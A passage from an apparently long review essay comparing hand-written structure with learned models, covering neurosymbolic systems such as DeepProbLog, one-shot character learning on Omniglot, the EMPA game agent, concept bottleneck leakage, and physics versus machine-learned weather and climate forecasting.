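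Inference gets harder as programs get richer. A program for a street scene might first draw the number of cars and then a position and colour for each. Two runs can then contain different sets of unknowns, and changing one early choice creates or deletes many later ones. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) notes that such randomness makes it less obvious how sequential Monte Carlo should compute its weights. Wood (2015), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference*, combined sequential Monte Carlo with Markov chains to handle programs in which a procedure calls itself a random number of times. Computation time is still a problem. In *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation*, Lim, Lim and colleagues (2025) sped up inference by a factor of 1.1 to 6 by having the computer process the steps of a loop in parallel, but this doesn't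 help much when the number of explanations doubles with each added choice.

A wrong answer can therefore come from the program or from the inference. If real broken sensors always stick on "high", the correct chance of a flood is 69%, but even a perfect calculation with the written program gives 81%, which is a structural error. If the modeller uses the right program but runs it only ten times, there is a 35% chance that none of the runs contains a flood, and more computation would fix this. To find out which problem they have, a modeller can generate artificial readings from the program and check whether inference recovers the hidden choices that produced them. If it fails, the modeller needs a better algorithm. If it succeeds but the program predicts real readings badly, the program is probably wrong.

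### Hand-written rules over a network's output

In one common neurosymbolic design, a network recognises symbols in raw data and hand-written rules reason over them. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard example, in which the system sees images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. A person writes the rule that the answer is the first digit plus the second. The network has to learn to recognise the digits from training data that label only the sums, not the individual digits.

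Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second image 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. Two combinations add up to 8, so the probability of that sum is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability assigned to 8. Manhaeve and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary network that classified each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums.

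| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The advantage of the rule grows as data become scarce, as theory predicts for a true constraint. The ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while the network inside DeepProbLog has to learn only 10 digits. With 300 pairs, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The digit recogniser also transferred to a new task. When Manhaeve and colleagues put it into a program for adding two-digit numbers, it reached 93.4% accuracy without further training, while an ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit examples reached 60.9%.

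Modelling errors in the training labels also helped. The researchers replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers, and accuracy on clean test data fell to 8.8% for the ordinary network and 46.4% for DeepProbLog. A version whose program allowed for random labels scored 73.2% and estimated the share of bad labels almost exactly. This result is more encouraging than Grünwald and van Ommen's example, in which a false assumption about noise led to wrong inferences, but here the researchers knew exactly what kind of noise they had added.

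The rule doesn't specify which image goes with which symbol, which causes a problem called a reasoning shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a version of the task with only four sums in training: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four right, since 3+2=5 and 3+3=6. Given a 3 and a 4 after training, it would answer 5 instead of 7. The full task, with all combinations of digits, provably has no such shortcuts, according to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026). Good results on the full task, the most popular benchmark, are therefore weak evidence that a network will learn the right symbols elsewhere.

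*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example. A car has a rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule treats the two alike, a network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time. Suppose engineers then add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The exception is sensible and the car obeys it, but the car may now drive at a pedestrian whom the network has labelled a red light. A proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would not prevent this, because it would apply only when the network outputs that symbol, whether or not a pedestrian is there.

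A few direct labels can help a lot. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained two networks to identify the faces of two coins, using only labels for whether the faces matched. Only 11% of training runs reached the intended solution, but 92% did when 10 of the examples also had one coin labelled. Such labels are usually missing in practice, and Marconato and colleagues consider preventing shortcuts without expensive labelling an open problem.

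Exact reasoning also becomes slow as the number of rules grows. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which an answer holds, a counting problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this work by training a network to choose the next step of a proof, so the system can concentrate on promising proofs. It beat earlier systems on standard benchmarks and handled larger sets of rules.

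### Networks that propose programs

In the other main design, the network writes the rules. A person supplies a language of building blocks, the network proposes programs in that language based on some examples, and the system runs each program and keeps those that reproduce the examples. Suppose the examples map 2 to 5 and 3 to 7. The system rejects $x + 3$, which maps 3 to 6, and accepts both $2x + 1$ and $x^2 - 3x + 7$. However, the first accepted program maps 4 to 9 and the second maps it to 11. Checking only eliminates programs that contradict the examples, so the system needs another way to choose among the rest, usually a preference for short programs.

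In these systems, the hand-written part is the programming language. A specialised language makes the search for a program quicker because it contains fewer programs, but it covers fewer problems, as the survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) points out. Many newer systems use a language model to write the program in a general-purpose language such as Python.

### Learning a character from one example

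The best-known evidence that hand-written structure helps when data are scarce comes from *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015). Lake and his colleagues collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a person or a model sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must find that character among 20 from the same alphabet, where guessing gives 5% accuracy.

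Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats each character as a small program for drawing it. The researchers wrote in that a character consists of strokes, that strokes consist of simpler movements, and that each stroke starts at some position relative to earlier ones. The probabilities factor accordingly:

$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)\,P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})$$

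Here $\psi$ is the plan for the character, $\theta^{(m)}$ is one person's unsteady attempt to draw it, and $I^{(m)}$ is the resulting image. The model used 30 alphabets to learn details such as which movements are common and how much people's strokes vary. Given a new image, it searches for a few likely drawing programs and tests how well each could have produced the other images.

BPL got 96.7% right, compared with 95.5% for people and 86.5% for a standard image-recognition network. When the researchers cut the training set to five alphabets, BPL still scored about 96%, while the network fell to about 77%. A version of BPL limited to one stroke per character scored 86%, slightly below the network's 86.5%, so BPL's advantage came from its particular structure, not just from having one. BPL could also draw new examples, and judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52%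 of the time.

The comparison favoured BPL in one respect, since it learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, and the networks had only the images. Later networks then caught up on part of the task. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum complained that much of the apparent progress came from easier versions of the test, such as choosing between characters from different alphabets. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, returned to the original version with a network, AttentiveMatcher, that compares parts of two images. These are the accuracies when a model has to judge each character separately:

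| Model | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Prototypical network | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| AttentiveMatcher | 97.5% | 79.0% |
| AttentiveMatcher, with rotated characters added | 98.3% | 95.1% |

With 30 alphabets, the network no longer needed the theory of pen strokes, and it reached 100% accuracy when it could also use the fact that no two test images showed the same character. With five alphabets, it was far behind until Polis and Ilin rotated the training characters and counted each rotated version as a new character, which nearly closed the gap. The network did worse when trained on pen positions instead of images, so access to pen recordings alone is unlikely to explain BPL's advantage.

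*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) described deep networks as close to optimal at recognising a character from one example. Progress on drawing was slower, and *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, came closer to human drawings than earlier networks but still fell short. Language models can now write the part of a model that people would otherwise write by hand. In *Coding the Visual World* (2026), GPT-5 was shown a page of handwriting and chose to write a program that simulates the separate strokes.

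### Learning a new game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to a world that responds to actions. Their agent, EMPA, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, learns the rules of simple video games by playing them. It starts with a good deal of knowledge. It represents the world as objects grouped into classes, and some of these objects move by themselves, chase or flee. It explains what happens when two objects touch using 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying, pushing back or teleporting. A game ends when no objects of some class remain.

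EMPA still has to learn which rules hold in a particular game. With 10 classes of object, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible sets of rules. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the most likely rules, simulates future moves with them, and deliberately brings together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games and measured efficiency by how many levels a player won and how many steps that took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent that learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the game, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first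 two levels and didn't finish the others within a million.

The world model accounts for only part of this difference. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's directed exploration with mostly random moves, it failed on many games even though it kept its concepts of objects and rules. Removing parts of its planner had similar effects. DDQN had neither directed exploration nor a planner, and most people finish these games in fewer steps than DDQN takes in its initial random exploration. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to recognise them in images.

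More recent results suggest that hand-written concepts are no longer the only way to learn this quickly. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of agent on 12 games of the same type. People solved 75% of the levels, EMPA 64%, DDQN 28%, and language models that reason in text before each move between 11% and 65%. Seven of the eight language models also came closer than EMPA to the number of steps people needed to win a level for the first time. EfficientZero, which learns its world model from scratch, was as far from human speed as DDQN.

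The language models didn't have EMPA's list of possible rules, but they got a general description of such games and hints about discovering rules. They had also learned from enormous amounts of text, much of which presumably describes keys, doors and enemies. So prior knowledge still matters, but a person doesn't have to write it into the agent. Once EMPA had worked out a level, it still needed fewer steps to win again, with a median of 34, close to the human 32. The language models needed 45 to 88, mainly because some of them repeated their first winning route even when they had noticed a shorter one.

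EMPA is also limited because its language can express only what happens when two objects collide, as *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) points out, and its inference is slow. It couldn't represent a rule that a door opens only when three statues stand in a row, however long it played.

### The cost of a fixed vocabulary

Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct test of how much accuracy a model loses when it is limited to human concepts. They usually classify images rather than predict change, but they isolate a choice that anyone listing a world model's variables by hand must make. A network first scores an image on concepts that people have named, such as "whiskers" and "tail". A second, usually simpler part then predicts the answer, such as "cat", from those scores alone. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct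 any that are wrong.

A model's accuracy is limited by the information in its concepts. In digit addition, naming both digits is enough to get every sum right. If the second concept gives only whether the second digit is odd or even, five digits remain possible, and the best model gets 20% of sums right when all digits are equally common. Without the second concept, it gets 10%. More data wouldn't raise either limit. For photographs, Debot and Marra (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that it is often infeasible to name everything that matters, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

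The usual way to recover the lost accuracy is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that pass from the image to the final prediction alongside the concepts. This can match the accuracy of an ordinary network. But when Debot and Marra switched the side channels off, many predictions changed, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Similarly, the networks in the river hybrids bypassed the hand-written stores.

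Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for relying on the side channel. On a task of judging from photographs whether a face is young, the penalty shifted much of the weight to named concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy barely changed (84.75% with the penalty, 84.94% without), so much of the reliance on unnamed information had been unnecessary. The penalty worked less well when the final step was too simple. For example, a weighted sum of two concepts cannot express the rule that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present, so the model has to send the missing combination through the side channel or get the answer wrong.

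Information can also get around the vocabulary without a side channel. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and a network can use small differences between them to carry something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Researchers call this leakage. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the answer when

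$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $C_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for it and $Y$ is the answer. Leakage may even raise accuracy, so a test score won't reveal it.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that can detect leaked information. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are meaningless, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should improve accuracy. This sharply lowered the accuracy of one existing design, so that design must have been using something other than the concepts. The paper's own model passed both tests. However, a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared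 four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" prevents most of this leakage, but it also discards the uncertainty in the scores. It doesn't fix a poor choice of concepts, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies as the basic limit on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

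### Clean test worlds and photographs

In several of these experiments, the hand-written part was correct by construction. The digit-addition program adds two digits, and the correct answer is defined as their sum. EMPA's games were written in the same game description language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were nearly always among the ones it could consider. When structural error is near zero, only estimation error remains, so more built-in structure will almost always look better. The experiments are good evidence of how much data a correct vocabulary can save, but not of how much accuracy an incomplete one would lose. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely. For example, EMPA assumes that a given collision always has the same effect, and a lock that sometimes fails to open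 would violate that assumption.

Omniglot is a less artificial test, because real people drew the characters, but the images contain only black ink on a white background. In a photograph, the pixels also depend on lighting, materials, camera angle and anything in front of the object. A program that explains the image has to describe all of these or treat them as noise. BPL's drawing program doesn't carry over directly to three-dimensional objects under realistic lighting, as Arriaga et al. (2024) note in *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning*.

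Milder kinds of built-in structure also have problems with photographs. Polis and Ilin's AttentiveMatcher worked well on natural images but didn't match the best existing methods. On Omniglot, it had learned to match corresponding strokes in two drawings, but on photographs it attended more to similar textures than to matching objects and their parts. They suggest that the network may have been too small and that useful parts and relations are harder to find in natural images. Photographs don't mark where one part ends and the next begins, as pen lifts do for the strokes of a letter.

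## Weather and climate models in operation and under warming

The atmosphere is at least as messy as a photograph, but physicists know the laws behind it far better. Forecast centres run hand-written and learned models side by side every day and can check their forecasts within days, so weather offers some of the best evidence on how the two compare at full scale.

### Three ways to model the atmosphere

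A physics model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly solves equations for how air moves, warms, cools and carries moisture. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with cells about 9 km wide on 137 vertical levels. The equations of motion come from Newton's laws and thermodynamics, and few meteorologists doubt them. But a thundercloud can fit inside one cell, so modellers also write approximations, called parametrisations, for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid.

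Structural error is most likely in these approximations, because a cell's average values don't determine what happens inside it. Let $w$ be the upward speed of the air and $q$ its moisture. The average upward transport of moisture in a cell is

$$\overline{wq} = \bar{w}\,\bar{q} + \overline{w'q'}$$

where bars mark averages over the cell and primes mark local departures from them. Suppose half the air rises at 1 metre per second with 12 grams of water per kilogram, and the other half sinks at the same speed with 8 grams. The average speed is zero, so $\bar{w}\,\bar{q}$ is zero, but the true transport is $(12-8)/2 = 2$. All of it comes from the last term, which the model can't compute from its averages, so a person has to propose a formula for it. River models have the same problem with patches of shallow and deep soil.

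These formulas still change substantially. In May 2026, ECMWF (2026) made fundamental changes to its approximation for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. In its forecasts, rain that forms over a warm sea now travels further inland, as it does in reality.

A fully learned model has no equations of motion. It predicts the change in the whole atmosphere over a fixed step, usually six hours, and then applies itself to its own output:

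$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere and $f_\theta$ is a neural network. ECMWF's learned ensemble model has 229 million fitted constants and uses grid cells about 30 km wide.

Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid. It keeps the equations of motion, which modellers call the dynamical core, and replaces the parametrisations with a network:

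$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Phi(x) + \Psi_\theta(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the hand-written core and $\Psi_\theta$ is the learned part. This puts the learning where people trust their own formulas least.

### Forecast scores in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF has run a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS since February 2025. In July 2025 it added a learned ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Forecasters need ensembles because small errors in the starting state grow quickly.

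The AIFS is more accurate than the IFS on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that its medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller. For rain the gain is about 10%, which makes a learned forecast about as good as a physics forecast issued half a day to a day later. The learned model also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it makes the storms too weak.

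Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found gains of up to 25% for the learned ensemble. The physics ensemble was still better for temperatures about 16 km up and, when they checked against weather stations, for wind near the ground. But ECMWF's technical advisory committee judged the AIFS better for surface wind, especially over Europe and over flat terrain, so which is better for wind probably depends on the place and the observations used. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that ECMWF's physics ensemble was substantially better than the learned one at every forecast horizon before any statistical correction.

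Some of the learned models' advantage comes from how forecasters measure error. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, for an average of 100. A forecast of 5 millimetres for both towns always has a total of 50. It scores better even though it describes weather that can't happen, and a network trained to minimise squared error will blur its forecasts in this way.

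This blurring shows up in a comparison organised through the World Meteorological Organization, to which 11 institutions had contributed forecasts. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the first results from 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024. Several national services had adapted GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned model, and the adapted versions' errors in temperature about 5.5 km up were close to those of ECMWF's physics model. ECMWF's own learned model had smaller errors. But after ten days, all the learned models had too little energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km. A Chinese model achieved the lowest error beyond day seven by suppressing the patterns it couldn't predict.

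Canada, Britain and ECMWF have tried to combine the strengths of both designs by using a learned forecast to steer a physics model. At each step, they adjust the physics model's patterns wider than 2,000 to 2,500 km slightly toward the learned forecast. The model's equations and parametrisations then compute the smaller-scale weather. The Canadian and British hybrids became about as accurate as ECMWF's physics model, the best of its kind. Their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the learned forecasts that guided them, apparently because the hybrids kept realistic small-scale detail and were penalised for misplacing it. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ECMWF's ensemble, using a different learned forecast to steer each physics forecast.

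### NOAA's pool of 62 forecasts

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) combines the two kinds of model more loosely, by pooling 31 forecasts from its physics ensemble with 31 from an AI ensemble since December 2025. Both ensembles begin from the same 31 starting states (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). The AI forecasts also differ from one another because each uses GraphCast weights from a different point in NOAA's additional training. The AI ensemble needs about 9% of the computing resources of the physics ensemble at the same resolution. Wang and colleagues report that the combined ensemble consistently outperforms each of the two on all major atmospheric fields.

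The pool that NOAA calls a hybrid combines AI forecasts with physics forecasts only after each has run. The AI model has no physics built in, including the equations of motion. If an AI forecast creates moisture from nothing, averaging it with the physics forecasts dilutes the error but doesn't correct it.

Pooling could help simply because 62 forecasts are more than 31. In an ensemble whose members scatter around their average as widely as the real weather does, the expected squared error of the average of $N$ members is

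$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error that would remain with unlimited members. Going from 31 to 62 members lowers this by only 1.6%. If the members scatter too little, as physics ensembles often do for surface temperature, the gain is smaller still.

The pool can also help because the two models make different mistakes. If the averages of the two ensembles have typical errors $a$ and $b$, with correlation $\rho$, the pool has a squared error of

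$$\frac{a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho ab}{4}$$

If the physics and AI forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, the squared error falls by 5%, about three times as much as it would from doubling the number of members. The two effects would be equal at a correlation of about 0.97. Any sizeable gain is therefore more likely to come from differences between the physics and AI errors than from the extra members, but NOAA's summary doesn't separate the two effects. NOAA could separate them by comparing the pool with 62 physics forecasts and with 62 AI forecasts, or by testing a mixed set of only 31.

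Other studies support this explanation. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate and Evans, 2026) combined ECMWF's learned ensemble with a British physics ensemble and found that the blend helped most when the two made different kinds of errors. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study of strong low-level winds in which a physics model and a learned model had opposite biases, so combining them cancelled part of the error. Pooling can't cancel a bias that only one half has. NOAA's pool predicts hurricane intensity worse than the physics ensemble does alone, presumably because the AI half makes hurricanes too weak.

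NOAA's documents differ on how good the AI ensemble is. Wang and colleagues call it comparable to the physics ensemble. NOAA's press release, reprinted in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), reports early results in which the AI ensemble extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* puts the gain at a day. None of the three specifies the variables or regions compared.

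The pool's success suggests that "comparable" better describes the AI and physics ensembles overall. If the AI ensemble's errors were 10% smaller, an equal pool of the two would beat the AI ensemble alone only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.79. The actual correlation seems likely to be higher, because both ensembles share their starting states and miss the same unpredictable turns in the weather. If the two are about equally good, pooling helps at any correlation below 1. The gain of a day probably applies to favourable measures such as large-scale pressure patterns. *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, by Shi, Bentley and colleagues, found that NOAA's single AI forecast predicts the height of pressure levels significantly better than its physics counterpart.

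### The dispute over record-breaking extremes

Average scores are a poor guide to how models perform in weather that has no precedent in the training data, where hand-written laws ought to be most useful. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on such weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first released in August 2025. They collected every case over land in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. Counting each grid cell separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone.

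Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Most of the learned models had smaller errors over all days, but the physics forecast had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The researchers compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. The result was the same when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record.

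Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison is unfair. Developers usually train a single-forecast model to keep its typical error small, so it outputs something close to the middle of the possible outcomes (the average if training minimises squared error, the median if absolute error), whereas the physics forecast is one possible outcome. They therefore compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction that has six fitted constants for each place and lead time.

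One of the main measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a record scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the same penalty over all possible temperature thresholds, so it measures the whole forecast.

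| | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over physics, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement over physics, chance of a record | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records per record forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times. The learned ensembles beat the uncorrected physics ensemble in every region, although WeatherGen's lead on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes. The correction greatly reduced missed records, but partly by predicting too many records.

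Averaging explains only part of what Zhang and colleagues found. If the temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees and the record is 39, an averaged forecast of 38 never predicts a record, while a single physics run predicts a record half the time. Averaging therefore explains why the learned models predict too few records. But on days that reach 40, the averaged forecast has a squared error of 4, while a run that lands on 36 or 40 at random has an average squared error of 8. If the physics forecast were just one random possibility, it would therefore have a larger error than the averaged forecast, even on record days. Yet it had a smaller error than GraphCast, whose training on squared error pushes its forecasts toward the average. The physics forecast must therefore have had better information about these events than GraphCast used, or been biased toward high temperatures.

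Wessel and colleagues' own data also support this. On record days, the high-resolution physics forecast was above the average of ECMWF's physics ensemble more than 80% of the time, whereas a random ensemble member would be above that average about half the time. The high-resolution forecast may have benefited from finer detail or from a bias in the ensemble.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the two studies. The researchers converted the same kind of single forecasts, from the same three learned models, to probabilities using what happened after each forecast. The only condition was that a higher forecast must never make high values less likely. If a model forecasts 37 degrees whenever the temperature reaches 40, this procedure turns its 37 into a forecast near 40. After the conversion,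 GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative on extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. The learned models apparently distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones well but understate how extreme the dangerous days will be. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they tested it on, so their scores show what the forecasts could achieve, not what a user would have got at the time.

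The choice of reference data matters almost as much as the choice of model. For 2022, ECMWF's operational weather data contained 795,818 heat records over land and its older historical reconstruction, ERA5, contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues' main results use the operational data. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles no longer consistently beat the physics ensemble, which predicted records better at some lead times. They then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, which should be the most independent test. WeatherNext2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, and WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better.

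The evidence therefore favours learned ensembles for heat, but it covers one variable in one year. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) adds two examples in which the AIFS came closer than the IFS to the observed heat, one in London in May and one in western France in June. The IFS has long underestimated peak temperatures in heatwaves, and several investigations have found no clear cause, even though researchers have had access to its equations for decades.

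A local record may also fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that breaks the May record in London is ordinary in Seville, so a learned model trained on the whole globe may transfer what it learned there. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. But learned models still underestimate the intensity of strong tropical cyclones, and researchers also disagree about how well they handle extremes in rivers.

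### Oceans up to four degrees warmer

Climate change will eventually produce conditions never recorded anywhere on Earth, and nobody can check forecasts of them yet. Researchers instead raise the sea surface temperature in a model and compare its response with that of conventional physics models.

*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier test of NeuralGCM gave plausible results with seas 1 or 2 degrees warmer but departed from physics models at 4 degrees. Chen and colleagues ran a newer version for 36 simulated years with seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer, and ran larger sets of one-year simulations at each degree from 1 to 4. Sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year, so the 3- and 4-degree runs were well outside the training data. The changes in global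 average temperature and rainfall and the main features of the winds in the lower atmosphere were similar to those in physics models, but the warming higher up and the circulation of the stratosphere differed.

The hand-written core probably helps because the equations of motion still hold in a warmer atmosphere. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that emphasised the core's role in constraining NeuralGCM's response to warming. They also fixed the average global surface pressure, and so roughly the total mass of air, to keep the simulations stable. But the network still has to learn processes such as convection from the present climate, and warming high above the tropics depends strongly on convection.

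Agreement with physics models is also an imperfect test, because these models have errors too. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) instead used observed trends from 1981 to 2014 in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*. Physics models exaggerated the warming high above the tropics in this period, and earlier studies had linked this error to the models' approximations for convection. NeuralGCM and ACE2, a fully learned climate model from the Allen Institute for AI, came much closer to the observed warming. If NeuralGCM differs from physics models at these heights in a 4-degree test, the error might therefore lie in the physics models.

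The same study shows that the core doesn't always help. ACE2 has no equations of motion, but it reproduced temperature trends near the surface and at different heights outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM did. Both models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States, perhaps because neither includes much detail about the land. However, both had trained on most of these years and received the observed sea temperatures, which already contain much of the warming, so the study didn't test them on unfamiliar warming.

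ACE2's ability to predict a much warmer climate is less certain. Chen and colleagues describe a test of its seasonal forecasts in which the model reproduced the usual effects of El Niño on winter weather but may have had trouble with extreme seasons outside its training data. ACE2 has no hand-written core, so its predictions for new conditions depend entirely on how the network extrapolates.

Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together, so a model trained on the past can't easily separate their effects, and more of the same data won't solve this. NeuralGCM doesn't take carbon dioxide as an input, so it can't predict what would happen if the gas increased while sea temperature stayed the same. ACE2 does, but in its training data carbon dioxide varies mostly along with sea temperature. A physics model represents the gas's absorption of radiation separately from sea temperature, so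 a user can change one without the other. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) say that AI climate models must, at a minimum, include influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough to vary them independently. They think it is infeasible to learn the response to such changes from observations alone.

### The physics model inside the training data

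Calling a weather model fully learned is somewhat misleading, because most such models learn from reanalysis. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with short forecasts from a physics model. In its simplest form, for one quantity at one place, the estimate is

$$x_a = x_f + K(y - x_f)$$

where $x_f$ is the forecast, $y$ is the observation, and $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable each one is. If the forecast is 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 22 and $K$ is 0.5, the reanalysis records 21. Where there are no observations nearby, it mostly records the physics model's forecast. ERA5, the usual training set, comes from an older version of the IFS. Learned models also usually start each new forecast from an estimate made in the same way.

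When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, it changed how the model treats snow on sea ice and the exchange between ocean and air, which altered the starting states that the AIFS receives. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, report that this made the existing AIFS worse, although its network had not changed. Retraining it with an extra five months of data from prototypes of the new system helped, but errors in Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than those of the old AIFS with the old starting states, when each was judged against its own system's estimate of the weather. The losses looked smaller when judged against observations. ECMWF (2026) considers it highly probable that each future version of the physics model will require a new version of the learned one.

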